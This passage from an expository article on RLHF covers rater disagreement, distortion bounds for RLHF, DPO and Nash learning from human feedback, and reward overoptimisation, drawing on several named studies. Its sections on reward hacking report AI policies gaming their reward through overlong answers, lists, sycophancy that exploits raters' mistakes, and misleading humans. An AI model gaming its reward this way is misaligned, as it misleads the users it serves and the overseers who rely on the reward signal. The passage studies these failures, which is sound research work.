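Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore trained reward models to predict a range of possible scores for each output. One version predicts an average $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$, and gives output $a$ this chance of beating output $b$:

$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2+s_b^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A large $s$ for the blunt answer would keep its chance of winning close to 60% against either opponent. A second version assigns a probability to each of several fixed score levels. More data does not necessarily shrink the range, because it represents disagreement and not uncertainty about the average.

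The researchers tested this on Anthropic's 2022 comparisons, in which some raters had chosen the more helpful output and others the less harmful one. The reward models had no information about which instruction applied to which comparison. The researchers then gave the reward models pairs of outputs, one safe and one harmful, for jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a model into giving harmful help.

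| Reward model | Training labels | Scored the harmful output higher | Agreed with raters about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Score levels, using the average | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Score levels, using the low end | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Combining the helpfulness and harmlessness labels produced a reward model that preferred the harmful output a quarter of the time. Predicting a range of scores for each output and judging it by the bottom 1% of that range improved the results, because this penalises outputs that were good by one standard and bad by the other. Using the average of the range did slightly worse than predicting a single score. The method also detected the conflict between the labels. In the version that predicted an average and a standard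 deviation, the outputs accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when all the labels concerned helpfulness and 77% when they all concerned harmlessness, but only 53% when the researchers combined the labels.

This is good evidence that a reward model can detect conflicting standards that nobody labelled. However, the conflict was between two sets of instructions, which is probably easier to detect than disagreement among people who follow the same instructions. The experiment also tested only the reward models' scores and did not train a policy on them. Using the low end of the range makes sense for safety, where one serious objection may be enough to rule out an output. It could do harm elsewhere, because raters disagree about outputs such as information about the Pell Grant.

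### How much a method can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how bad the loss can get. Each person in their model has a utility between 0 and 1 for every output, and chooses $x$ over $y$ with probability $\sigma(\beta(u(x)-u(y)))$. Here $\beta$ is how sharply choices track utility, and it is unrelated to the weight on the KL penalty, which earlier sections also called $\beta$. The distortion of a training method is the largest value, over all possible populations, of this ratio:

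$$\frac{\text{best achievable average utility}}{\text{average utility the method delivers}}.$$

A distortion of 1 is perfect, while a distortion of 2 means that in the worst case people get half of what they could have had.

The example with groups A and B fits this framework if each group gets zero utility from the output it rejects. Rescaling the utilities so that the largest is 1 gives $\beta = 3$. When A's share is just above 66.2%, RLHF without a KL penalty chooses output 1, which has an average utility of about 0.22, over output 2, which has an average utility of about 0.34. The ratio of the higher average to the lower is 1.53.

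Gölz and colleagues proved that if each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}},$$

which is close to $\beta/2$ when $\beta$ is large. They did this by constructing a population whose comparisons carry no information. Suppose $\beta$ is 4.6. One special output is worth 1 to 2.3% of people and nothing to everyone else. Every other output is worth 0.01 to the remaining 97.7% and nothing to the 2.3%. The minority almost always chooses the special output, the majority very slightly prefers anything else, and the two effects cancel. Every pair of outputs then splits raters evenly, so no method can find the special output except by luck, although its average utility is 2.34 times that of any other.

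RLHF has a weaker guarantee. Without a KL constraint, it chooses the output with the highest Borda count, and Gölz and colleagues proved that its distortion is at most the square of the expression above. For large $\beta$, its worst-case distortion is at least about $\beta$, which is twice the unavoidable minimum. DPO gives the same results in this analysis.

| Chance of choosing a perfect output over a worthless one | $\beta$ | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for RLHF without a KL constraint |
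|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.2 | 1.37 | 1.89 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 2.34 | 5.50 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 3.46 | 11.97 |

### How a KL constraint can make the loss worse

Gölz and colleagues found that keeping the policy close to the starting model, as the KL penalty does, can make the worst case far worse. They set a maximum KL divergence instead of penalizing it, and showed that the two approaches produce the same policies.

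Their example has three outputs. Most people love output $c$, get a little value from $a$ and get none from $b$. A tiny minority loves $b$ and gets no value from $a$ or $c$. Output $c$ is very common in the comparison data, but the starting model almost never produces it. This mismatch could happen if a developer reused ratings of a different model's outputs.

Nearly all the data on $a$ and $b$ then come from comparisons with $c$, which both usually lose. Output $b$ loses slightly less often because the few raters who favor it choose it almost every time, so it gets a higher score than $a$. The reward model correctly ranks $c$ first, but the KL constraint prevents the policy from choosing $c$. The policy has to choose between $a$ and $b$, which the reward model ranks in the wrong order.

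The worst case grows exponentially with $\beta$. Output $a$ can be worth about six times as much on average as the output RLHF chooses when $\beta = 4.6$, and about 640 times as much when $\beta = 10$. If the two outputs in a comparison are not drawn independently, for example because the developer deliberately pairs certain kinds of output, the distortion can exceed any limit, whatever $\beta$ is.

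### Why a game between policies does better

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) trains a model to predict which of two outputs people would prefer, instead of giving each output a single score. It then treats training as a game between two policies, in which each policy's goal is to produce outputs that people prefer to the other's. At equilibrium, the chosen policy wins at least half the time against every policy that the KL constraint allows.

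In the example with three outputs, the opponent can hardly ever produce $c$ either, so the result depends on how $a$ does against $b$. With $\beta = 4.6$, people prefer $a$ to $b$ about 71% of the time, so NLHF chooses $a$. It would also choose the blunt answer in the medical example, since that answer beats each of the others. If majorities preferred the blunt answer to the hedged one, the hedged one to the refusal, and the refusal to the blunt answer, NLHF would mix all three.

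Gölz and colleagues proved that NLHF's distortion never exceeds the unavoidable minimum, with or without a KL constraint. The proof relies on the shape of the logistic curve, which is steepest where two utilities are equal and flattens as they move apart. The ratio of its slope at the centre, $1/4$, to its average slope over the full range of utilities, $(\sigma(\beta)-1/2)/\beta$, is the lower bound given above. The NLHF policy at least ties with the best allowed policy head to head, so the proof accounts for the flattening only once. The proof for RLHF accounts for it twice, because RLHF compares outputs by how well each does against a third party.

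NLHF does not recover the lost intensity of raters' preferences. With only two outputs, it chooses the one that wins more comparisons, so it makes the same mistake as RLHF when A's share is between 66.2% and 75%. It also needs enough comparisons between the outputs that the policy can produce, and these are rare in the example with $c$. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) argues that planning for the toughest possible opponent is pessimistic and may not be the right goal for a language model.

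### The case for RLHF

Gölz and colleagues' exponential example depends on the outputs in the comparison data being very different from those the starting model produces. They left open what happens when the two match. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a 2026 reply by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, largely answers that question. Nika Haghtalab is an author of both papers.

Oko and colleagues studied RLHF with reward clipping, which keeps scores within fixed limits. If the comparison data come from the same distribution as the starting model's outputs, the distortion grows only in proportion to $\beta$, so the exponential loss is not inherent to RLHF. No method can improve on that growth by more than a constant factor.

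When the distributions differ, the loss depends on $B$, an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between an output's probability in the comparison data and its probability under the starting model. In what Oko and colleagues call a representative range of KL penalties, the distortion grows roughly as $\beta B$. Because $B$ is a logarithm, it rises slowly as the ratio grows. An output 100 times as common in the data as in the starting model's outputs gives a $B$ of about 4.6, and one a million times as common gives about 13.8. In Gölz and colleagues' example, the starting model must almost never produce $c$, which makes $B$ very large.

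According to the reply, then, a mismatch causes some unavoidable loss, which the lay summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* describes as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. Developers can keep the mismatch small by collecting ratings of the starting model's own outputs. Developers who train on public datasets, or on votes from sites such as Stack Exchange, may have a larger mismatch.

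Oko and colleagues make a good case that disagreement among raters does not usually cause RLHF to fail. But they defend RLHF as a utilitarian method, one that aims for high average utility. Even a distortion proportional to $\beta$ allows the reversal between outputs 1 and 2.

### What the bounds mean for deployed models

A low bound is guaranteed to hold for every population that meets the assumptions, while a high bound only shows that a bad case exists, and that case may be very rare. Even the bad cases can be less serious than the ratio suggests. In the population used to prove the lower bound, the special output has an average utility of only 0.023 out of 1, compared with about 0.01 for the others.

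Measured losses can be much smaller than the bounds. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They generated one comparison from each person's ratings, trained on those comparisons, and used other people's ratings to measure the result. Each comparison always favored the coffee the person had rated higher, so $\beta$ was infinite and the theory guaranteed nothing. Yet for the worst-served of six overlapping groups, the best single policy for that group would on average have provided only 28% more utility than NLHF did.

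In the same experiment, when the four coffees were served at random, with no training, the worst-served group would have had only 12% more utility under its best single policy. NLHF raised average utility across the population but lowered it for several groups, so the average hid their losses. The researchers chose some of the groups because their tastes differed from the average, and choosing among four coffees is much simpler than choosing what a chatbot should say. They did not test RLHF.

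Nobody can calculate a deployed chatbot's distortion from its comparison data, because that would require knowing how much each user values each output. The bounds also rest on assumptions that may be too optimistic. They treat each prompt separately, so they leave out errors in generalising from one prompt to another. They also assume that a given difference in utility affects everyone's choices equally. Whitfill and Slocum suggest that people are as consistent about spelling mistakes as about dangerous medical advice. If so, comparisons contain even less information about strength of preference than the bounds allow for.

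Average utility is a debatable goal. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) defends it as following from widely accepted axioms. Halpern and colleagues point out that it treats an output worth 2 to everyone as equal to one worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half, although many people would think the first fairer. Developers can't judge fairness in this way from one comparison per person, because the data can't distinguish a population that is indifferent from one split into two opposed camps. Under some further assumptions, two comparisons per person would be enough, provided the developer kept track of who made them.

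All these guarantees apply only to the population the raters come from. If a developer recruits from a skewed source, low distortion means only that the model serves people like the raters reasonably well. In the earlier case where A was 60% of the population but 90% of the pool, NLHF would choose output 1, as RLHF does.

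## How optimisation exploits the gap between raters and everyone else

A wrong score does no harm until training begins. Training then searches for outputs with high scores, and an output can score highly because it is good or because its score is inflated. The harder the search, the more it tends to find outputs with inflated scores.

### What counts as reward hacking

Reward hacking is a gain in score without a matching gain in what the reward stands for. This definition doesn't specify whether the reward stands for the raters' preferences or the interests of everyone the model serves. People who disagree about whether a model has hacked its reward may therefore disagree only about which of these the reward stands for.

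A policy can please its raters while displeasing other people. Suppose the raters are all graduates who like dense, technical answers, and the policy learns to write them. This is a problem only if the reward is meant to represent the public's interests rather than the raters' preferences, because the policy then scores higher while serving the public less well.

A policy can also exploit mistakes that raters would take back on reflection, such as when they choose a confident answer that contains a false claim. Sycophancy often exploits mistakes of this kind.

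The policy can also exploit the reward model's errors, which are most common where there are few labels. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of length. If longer answers were always better among the outputs raters saw, the reward model may learn to score longer answers higher without limit, and the policy then writes answers far longer than any rater would want.

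Showing the finished outputs to the original raters would tell these cases apart. The raters would still approve of the dense answers. They would approve of the confident answer until somebody pointed out its false claim, and they would reject the endless answer immediately.

A narrow pool directly causes the dense answers, because other readers would have scored them lower. It makes raters' mistakes worse only where the missing people would have noticed them. A pool without doctors will approve more bad medical advice, but recruiting a wider pool can't remove a mistake that nearly everyone makes. Coyne argues that when raters serve as evidence about harm, including a wide range of people matters more than representing each group in proportion to its numbers.

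Extra raters help only if each is right more often than not, a condition of Condorcet's jury theorem. If 101 raters judge independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time. That falls to about 2% if a shared weakness cuts each rater's chance to 40%.

Labels are thin mostly when raters have covered too few prompts and outputs, but a narrow pool of raters can also leave whole subjects unrated. InstructGPT's raters worked almost entirely in English and were generally meant to skip items beyond their expertise, so the reward model had to extrapolate to much of the material in other languages and specialist subjects.

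*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a stricter definition of reward hacking. A policy counts only if optimising a reward that is imperfectly correlated with the true reward leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy. A policy that improves the true reward, but by much less than its score suggests, would not qualify.

### How much the search amplifies a mismatch

Under a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, as before, the optimal policy multiplies each output's starting probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the rewards of the starting model's outputs on some prompt follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Multiplying by $\exp(r/\beta)$ moves this distribution up by $1/\beta$ without changing its shape. The KL divergence from the starting model is then $1/(2\beta^2)$, so the gain in average reward, $1/\beta$, equals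 $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$.

Best-of-$n$ sampling is a simpler way to optimise, and its effects are easier to work out. The model writes $n$ outputs, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. With $n = 16$ and normally distributed scores, the chosen output's score is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean.

How much a group gains depends on the correlation $\rho$ between its utility and the reward. If the two are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, an output with reward $r$ has an expected utility of $\rho r$ for the group. The highest-reward output of 16 samples has an expected reward of about 1.77, so best-of-16 raises the group's expected utility by about $1.77\rho$.

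| Correlation of the group's utility with the reward | How often the group and the reward agree on a random pair of outputs | Gain from best-of-16 | Gain from best-of-1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 80% | +1.41 | +2.59 |
| 0.3 | 60% | +0.53 | +0.97 |
| −0.2 | 44% | −0.35 | −0.65 |

Before the search, all three groups were equally well served. With 16 samples, the best-served and worst-served groups are 1.77 standard deviations apart, and with 1,000 they are 3.24 apart. Most developers would read an agreement rate of 44% as near-indifference, yet the group with that rate loses more as the number of samples grows. If the groups make up 60%, 30% and 10% of users, average utility still rises by almost one standard deviation at $n = 16$.

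The composition of the pool affects these correlations. Suppose two groups have unrelated tastes, and the reward model learns an average of their utilities, weighted by each group's share of the pool. If the pool is split 60 to 40, matching the population, best-of-16 gives the larger group a benefit of 1.47 and the smaller one 0.98. If the pool is split 90 to 10, the larger group gets 1.76 and the smaller one 0.20. The population average falls only from 1.27 to 1.13, but the smaller group loses four-fifths of its benefit.

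### When more optimisation undoes its own gains

If scores and quality follow a joint normal distribution, a group that benefits from a little optimisation benefits from more. This often fails for real reward models, because a few outputs can score very high despite their low quality.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) contains a small example with three possible outputs. The starting model produces the first two 49% of the time each and the third 2% of the time. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but the reward also includes a spurious component that favours the third, so their rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Before training, reward and acceptability have a correlation of 0.88, which is better than for any group in the table above. Applying the formula for the optimal policy gives these averages:

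| KL weight $\beta$ | Share of the third output | Average reward | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| 0.03 | 7% | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| 0.002 | 99.9% | 0.64 | 0.40 |

Weak optimisation mostly replaces the second output with the first, which is a real improvement. Strong optimisation then replaces the first with the third, and acceptability falls far below where it started. During this process, called overoptimisation, the average reward keeps rising, so a developer who watched only the reward would not notice the fall in acceptability.

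The arithmetic is the same whether the spurious component comes from an error in the network or from a real preference that the raters hold and the public doesn't.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the KL penalty can fail completely if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that their probability falls more slowly than exponentially as they get larger. Suppose the chance of an error larger than $t$ falls as $1/t^3$. An error above one million then has a chance of one in $10^{18}$. A policy that produces such an error once in every thousand responses raises its average reward by about 1,000 points, with a KL divergence of only about 0.03. The other 999 responses are no better than before, so the extra reward brings no gain in utility. With normally distributed scores, the same gain in reward would require a divergence of 500,000.

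Kwa and colleagues also searched for extreme scores in existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed errors. They prove that, with such errors, loosening the KL penalty can raise utility without limit. So this failure may affect future reward models but probably doesn't affect current ones. Light tails don't protect the group with a correlation of −0.2, though, which loses even though every quantity in that example is normally distributed.

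### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when improving a policy by one reward can never make it worse by another. They call two rewards hackable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi'),$$

where $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the average totals a policy earns under each reward. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable.

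One of their examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom, switching to a set of rooms with a higher proxy score never lowers the true value. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although it is worth half as much to the owner.

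Even the better proxy fails once the robot can act at random. Cleaning the attic half the time earns a proxy score of 0.5 and a true value of 0.5, while always cleaning the kitchen earns a proxy score of 0 and a true value of 1. Skalse and colleagues proved a general result for environments with finitely many states and actions. If the available policies include every small variation on some policy, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all the available policies identically or one of them scores every policy the same. With three possible outputs, for example, a policy is a point in a triangle, and each reward rises across the triangle in one fixed direction. Unless the two directions match, some change in policy raises one reward and lowers the other.

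Considering only policies that already score well doesn't help, because that set still includes all the small variations of those policies. When the set of policies is finite, there are always unhackable pairs of reward functions that rank policies differently. But language model training adjusts probabilities continuously, so it isn't choosing from a finite set.

The rated objective is therefore hackable unless it ranks policies exactly as the wider objective does. It is hackable with a pool of 40 freelancers and almost certainly with a random sample of a million people, so the theorem gives no special reason to worry about narrow pools. The theorem shows only that some policy change would raise the rated objective while lowering the wider one, not how large the loss would be or how likely training is to make that change. Skalse and colleagues call their definition of hackability arguably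 too strict.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a more specific failure that is closer to the problem of a narrow rater pool. In its model, people care about $L$ attributes of the world, but the proxy includes only some of them. All the attributes compete for limited resources, so a system that optimises the proxy takes resources from the attributes the proxy leaves out.

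"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Total utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The system optimises a proxy that includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose these two start at 2 each and the others at about 6.8 each, for a total utility of 17.6. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, total utility rises to 20, when all four attributes equal 5. It then falls to 14.1 if diversity and well-being end at zero.

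Two conditions guarantee that utility eventually falls below any chosen level:

- Pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. Formally, the feasible states with utility of at least $u$ must form a closed and bounded set for every $u$. Diminishing returns and rising costs for each attribute are enough, under some technical assumptions.
- At least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough to do that much damage. In the example, a floor of zero limits the loss.

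The result also assumes that the system optimises a fixed proxy as far as possible. A KL penalty or a new round of ratings would make that assumption false.

A pool omits an attribute when none of its raters cares about it. If everyone in the pool reads English fluently, for example, their ratings may give no weight to whether a learner could follow the answer, and clarity for learners competes with concision and nuance. Adding a few raters who care gives the attribute some weight, but a small weight recovers only a little of the loss. If the recommender's proxy gave diversity and well-being a tenth as much weight as the other two attributes, the total would end at 15.5 instead of 14.1. With half as much weight, it would end at 19.0. Coyne's wide range of raters may be enough to alert a developer to a harm, but a reward model that averages their ratings can still give that harm little weight.

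Small errors of the opposite kind, where a proxy rewards something that has no value in itself, can also do serious harm. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a system that must pass through an intermediate state to reach its goal. The proxy's only error is that it gives a twentieth of the goal's reward for being in the intermediate state. After reaching the goal, the system must go a long time without reward, so the best policy under the proxy is to stay in the intermediate state forever. This is a constructed worst case, but raters could easily cause such an error by rewarding steps that usually lead to a good result.

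### What experiments with simulated raters measured

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI made the best-known measurements of overoptimisation in 2022. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of runs they needed, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as a "gold" standard. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, always marking the output with the higher gold score as the better one. They then trained smaller reward models on these labels, optimised against those models and scored the results with the gold model.

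The gold score first rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. Let $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ be the distance from the starting model. Two simple formulas fitted the gold score, one for best-of-$n$ and one for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(a - b\log d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods. In the best-of-$n$ formula, the gold score peaks at $d = a/(2b)$, and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using runs with up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted results with up to 60,000.

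Larger reward models gave higher gold scores and a slower decline. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times instead of once did not change the gold score, while using four times as many comparisons improved it considerably. A larger policy gained less from optimisation because it started out better, but it did not overoptimise more. The KL penalty worked like stopping early and gave no better gold score at a given distance from the initial policy, although the researchers warned that this might depend on their settings.

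"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the eventual decline in the gold score mainly to outputs unlike any in the training data. Ordinary noise in the scores would make the gold score rise more slowly than expected, as it does for the group with a correlation of 0.3, but would not make it fall.

These curves are weak evidence about whose values a model learns, though they often appear in arguments about it. The gold model supplied both the training labels and the final scores, so the study included no preferences from outside the rater pool. Gao and colleagues measured the exploitation of reward-model errors. They name the mismatch between raters' labels and what people actually want as a further source of overoptimisation, and give its absence from their setup as the study's main limitation.

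Overoptimisation also occurs in DPO and related methods, which skip the separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality.

Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, explain how having few labels per output can mislead training even when the policy stays close to its starting model. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an output whose reward is one point lower still wins 27% of comparisons. If it appears in the data only once and happens to win, DPO raises its probability. DPO likewise lowers the probability of a good output that loses its only comparison, so training can damage a model that was already good. For datasets of any size, they construct cases with three outputs in which DPO and several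 of its relatives have at least a 10% chance of ending up clearly worse than the best available policy. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons had only one rater, so the data would not have revealed which wins and losses were due to chance.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the achievable gain depends on the amount of data. For $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, it grows roughly as

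$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}.$$

$M$ comparisons can involve at most $2M$ outputs, and the developer knows nothing about the rest. Training can therefore do no better than find the best of those $2M$. If output quality is normally distributed, the expected quality of that best output grows only as $\sqrt{\log M}$. Loosening the KL budget without collecting more data gains nothing and risks overoptimisation, so the budget should grow with $\log M$.

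Aouad and colleagues tested the formula on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the best achievable gain when the labels had no noise, and about 95% to 96% when they were noisy. The 500-fold increase in data across that range raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%.

Again, one simulated rater supplied every label. More comparisons from a narrow pool would let the developer optimise further towards what those people want. Combined with the best-of-16 example, this suggests that a group whose utility has a correlation of 0.3 with the pool's would get 0.3 of the extra gain, and a group with a negative correlation would lose more than it did with less data.

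Collecting new comparisons between rounds of training has a similar limit. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model each time, would raise the final gold score by $b\,d\log k$. The new labels correct the reward model where the policy has moved beyond the old ones, but if they come from the same pool of raters, they still reflect that pool's tastes.

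### Reward models that make the same mistakes

If reward models make different mistakes, averaging several should leave less error for optimisation to exploit. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), an early test with simulated labels, reported encouraging results. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues then tested the idea mainly on human comparisons in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) and got more mixed results.

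In one study, researchers pretrained Google's T5 language model five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which also changed the sample of text it saw. They then trained five reward models from each copy. The 25 reward models of a given size were about equally accurate on ordinary test comparisons. But when two from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 candidate outputs, they ranked different ones highest more than half the time, both for summaries of Reddit posts and for helpful dialogue. Test accuracy is therefore a poor guide to what a reward model will favour once a policy optimises against it.

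Ensembles of five reward models did help. On the Reddit summaries, best-of-$n$ using the largest reward models beat the starting model 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with five from the same pretraining run and 90% with five from different pretraining runs.

But some reward hacks persisted with every ensemble of reward models. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both the answers raters chose and the answers they rejected were lists. After training against the ensemble, roughly half of the policy's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length, although the ones raters chose had been only slightly longer than the ones they rejected. When the reward was factual accuracy instead, summaries became short and left out numbers, presumably because a vague sentence is harder to get wrong.

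Eisenstein and colleagues attribute this to all the reward models extrapolating in the same direction. Correlated errors limit how much averaging helps, as they do with labels from the same rater. If the errors of any two reward models have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five models reduces the error variance to 60% of a single model's, and averaging more can never reduce it below 50%. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that ensembles reduce reward hacking when their members are unbiased, but notes that members built on the same base model may be biased.

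An ensemble of reward models can't correct a blind spot that all the raters share, because every model in it learns from the same ratings. If no rater minded a patronising tone, five reward models will all score it as harmless.

Raters in a homogeneous pool may agree because they make the same errors, and their agreement can be mistaken for confidence. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that disagreement among judges reveals only the errors that differ between them. Methods that discount the reward where raters disagree, such as the one Singha (2026) proposes in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, therefore miss the errors that raters share.

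A separate model used to evaluate a policy can also share the reward model's errors. Eisenstein and colleagues scored their policies with a larger reward model trained on the same ratings and with PaLM 2, a general language model that had not seen those ratings. PaLM 2 detected more reward hacking. A developer who checks a policy with a second reward model trained on the same raters' judgements is likely to miss some of it.

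Combining more varied judges may only delay the problem. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), several language models judged a policy's answers to school mathematics problems. The policy's accuracy improved at first, then fell with longer training while the judges' combined reward kept rising. The same had happened with a single judge. The paper compares this to polling a group of people, which reduces noise but leaves any bias they share.

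### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies varied only the breadth of the rater pool and measured the effect on overoptimisation. A brief search found no study that did, though one may exist. The claim that a narrow pool causes more reward hacking therefore rests on theory and on evidence about separate steps of the process.

The closest experiment, *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), simulated 13 raters by giving different language models different prompts, and flipped 25% of their choices at random to imitate human inconsistency. It compared them with a single GPT-4 prompt, which agreed with human raters 65% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with one another (66%). The varied, noisy feedback reproduced the overoptimisation that occurs with human ratings. The single prompt led to noticeably different results on overoptimisation, despite its similar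 accuracy.

Most of the effect appears to have come from the flipped labels, which make the reward model less accurate, rather than from the variety of raters, so the result is weak evidence that a broader pool makes overoptimisation worse. The same 13 simulated raters, without the flipping, also judged the finished models, so the experiment had no outsiders whose satisfaction could fall while the raters' rose.

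The robot experiment described earlier varied the number of human raters while keeping the number of comparisons fixed, but its larger pool may also have contained more careless people. The experiment that trained language models on ratings from men or women, or from liberals or conservatives, isolated the effect of who the raters were but did not measure what happened as optimisation became stronger.

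To test this directly, researchers would recruit a narrow pool and a broad pool of raters, equal in size and given the same prompts, instructions, workloads and screening for carelessness. They would train policies on each pool's ratings at several KL distances, then show the outputs to two groups of held-out raters, one recruited like the narrow pool and one drawn from the target population. If approval of the policy trained on the narrow pool's ratings kept rising among people like those raters but fell among the target population, the cause would be the pool's tastes. If approval fell in both groups at the same distance, the more likely cause would be errors in the reward model, and a broader pool might not help. Some held-out raters would also need time and expert help to check the answers, because otherwise a mistake that both groups make would count as a success.

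## Behaviours models have learned from what raters reward

Without that experiment, the best evidence about narrow rater pools comes from specific behaviours that researchers have traced to what raters rewarded. A pool's narrowness explains such a behaviour only to the extent that people outside the pool would have rated the same outputs differently.

### Hedging and confidence

InstructGPT's refusal to predict what a cannonball does to a pumpkin is the simplest case, because any other pool of raters would have received the same instruction to reward humility. Ouyang and colleagues also asked InstructGPT why it is important to eat socks after meditating. It replied that there was no clear answer, then offered several theories, including that eating a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state. The researchers suspected that the model accepted silly questions because few training prompts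 contained false premises. They didn't retrain the model to test this explanation or the one about humility. They chose the prompts to illustrate mistakes and didn't count how often the mistakes happened.

Rewarding humility may also have made InstructGPT more truthful. It gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. When asked to work only from a supplied text, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But GPT-3 had no training on human ratings, so the comparison covers OpenAI's whole procedure and can't show how much the instruction to reward humility contributed.

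Raters left to their own judgement seem to penalise refusals more than factual errors. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had one group of crowdworkers score the quality of 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, mostly written by language models, and a separate group mark the errors in them. Refusing to answer lowered an output's quality score most, while factual errors and misreadings of the source text lowered it much less.

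The researchers then added hidden instructions that made models write either confidently or cautiously, and carefully checked a sample of the outputs themselves. The crowdworkers missed many factual errors, especially in confident outputs. They also thought cautious outputs contained more factual errors than ordinary ones. The researchers had found fewer, apparently because cautious outputs were shorter and made fewer claims. Ratings of assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68, though this may be partly because good answers tend to sound assured.

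It is less certain that training passes this preference on to models. At the same quality score, Meta's Llama 2 13B, trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B, trained without the reinforcement learning step. The models differ in many other ways, and the three researchers, two of whom worked at Cohere, call the evidence preliminary.

Raters may not be the only source of a model's preference for polished writing. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) examined an open-source reward model before and after training on Anthropic's 2022 comparisons. The model scored eloquent text 1.40 points higher than otherwise similar text before this training, and 0.81 points higher afterwards. Anthropic's raters therefore seem to have weakened a bias that the model had picked up from older datasets.

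Hosking and colleagues recruited only native English speakers, so their experiment can't show whether other people are less impressed by a confident tone. But whether a claim is false doesn't depend on who reads it, so more varied raters would catch more false claims only if they knew more or checked more. Hosking and colleagues accordingly suggest using trained and well-motivated raters.

### Longer answers

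The evidence on length is thinner. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 experiment by Singhal and colleagues, in which a policy trained with a reward model based on Stack Exchange votes wrote long answers of reduced quality. Hosking and colleagues cite another experiment, in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions contained errors. People still preferred ChatGPT's answers to human ones in a minority of cases (39%), and the researchers who ran the experiment attributed this preference partly to ChatGPT's wordy, chatty style.

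Even a slight preference for length among raters can have a large effect. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, summaries doubled in length, mostly because the reward model extended a weak pattern too far. The original raters might well have disliked the longer summaries. A broader pool would have prevented the growth only if the new raters had preferred shorter summaries strongly enough to cancel the pattern.

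### Agreeing with the user

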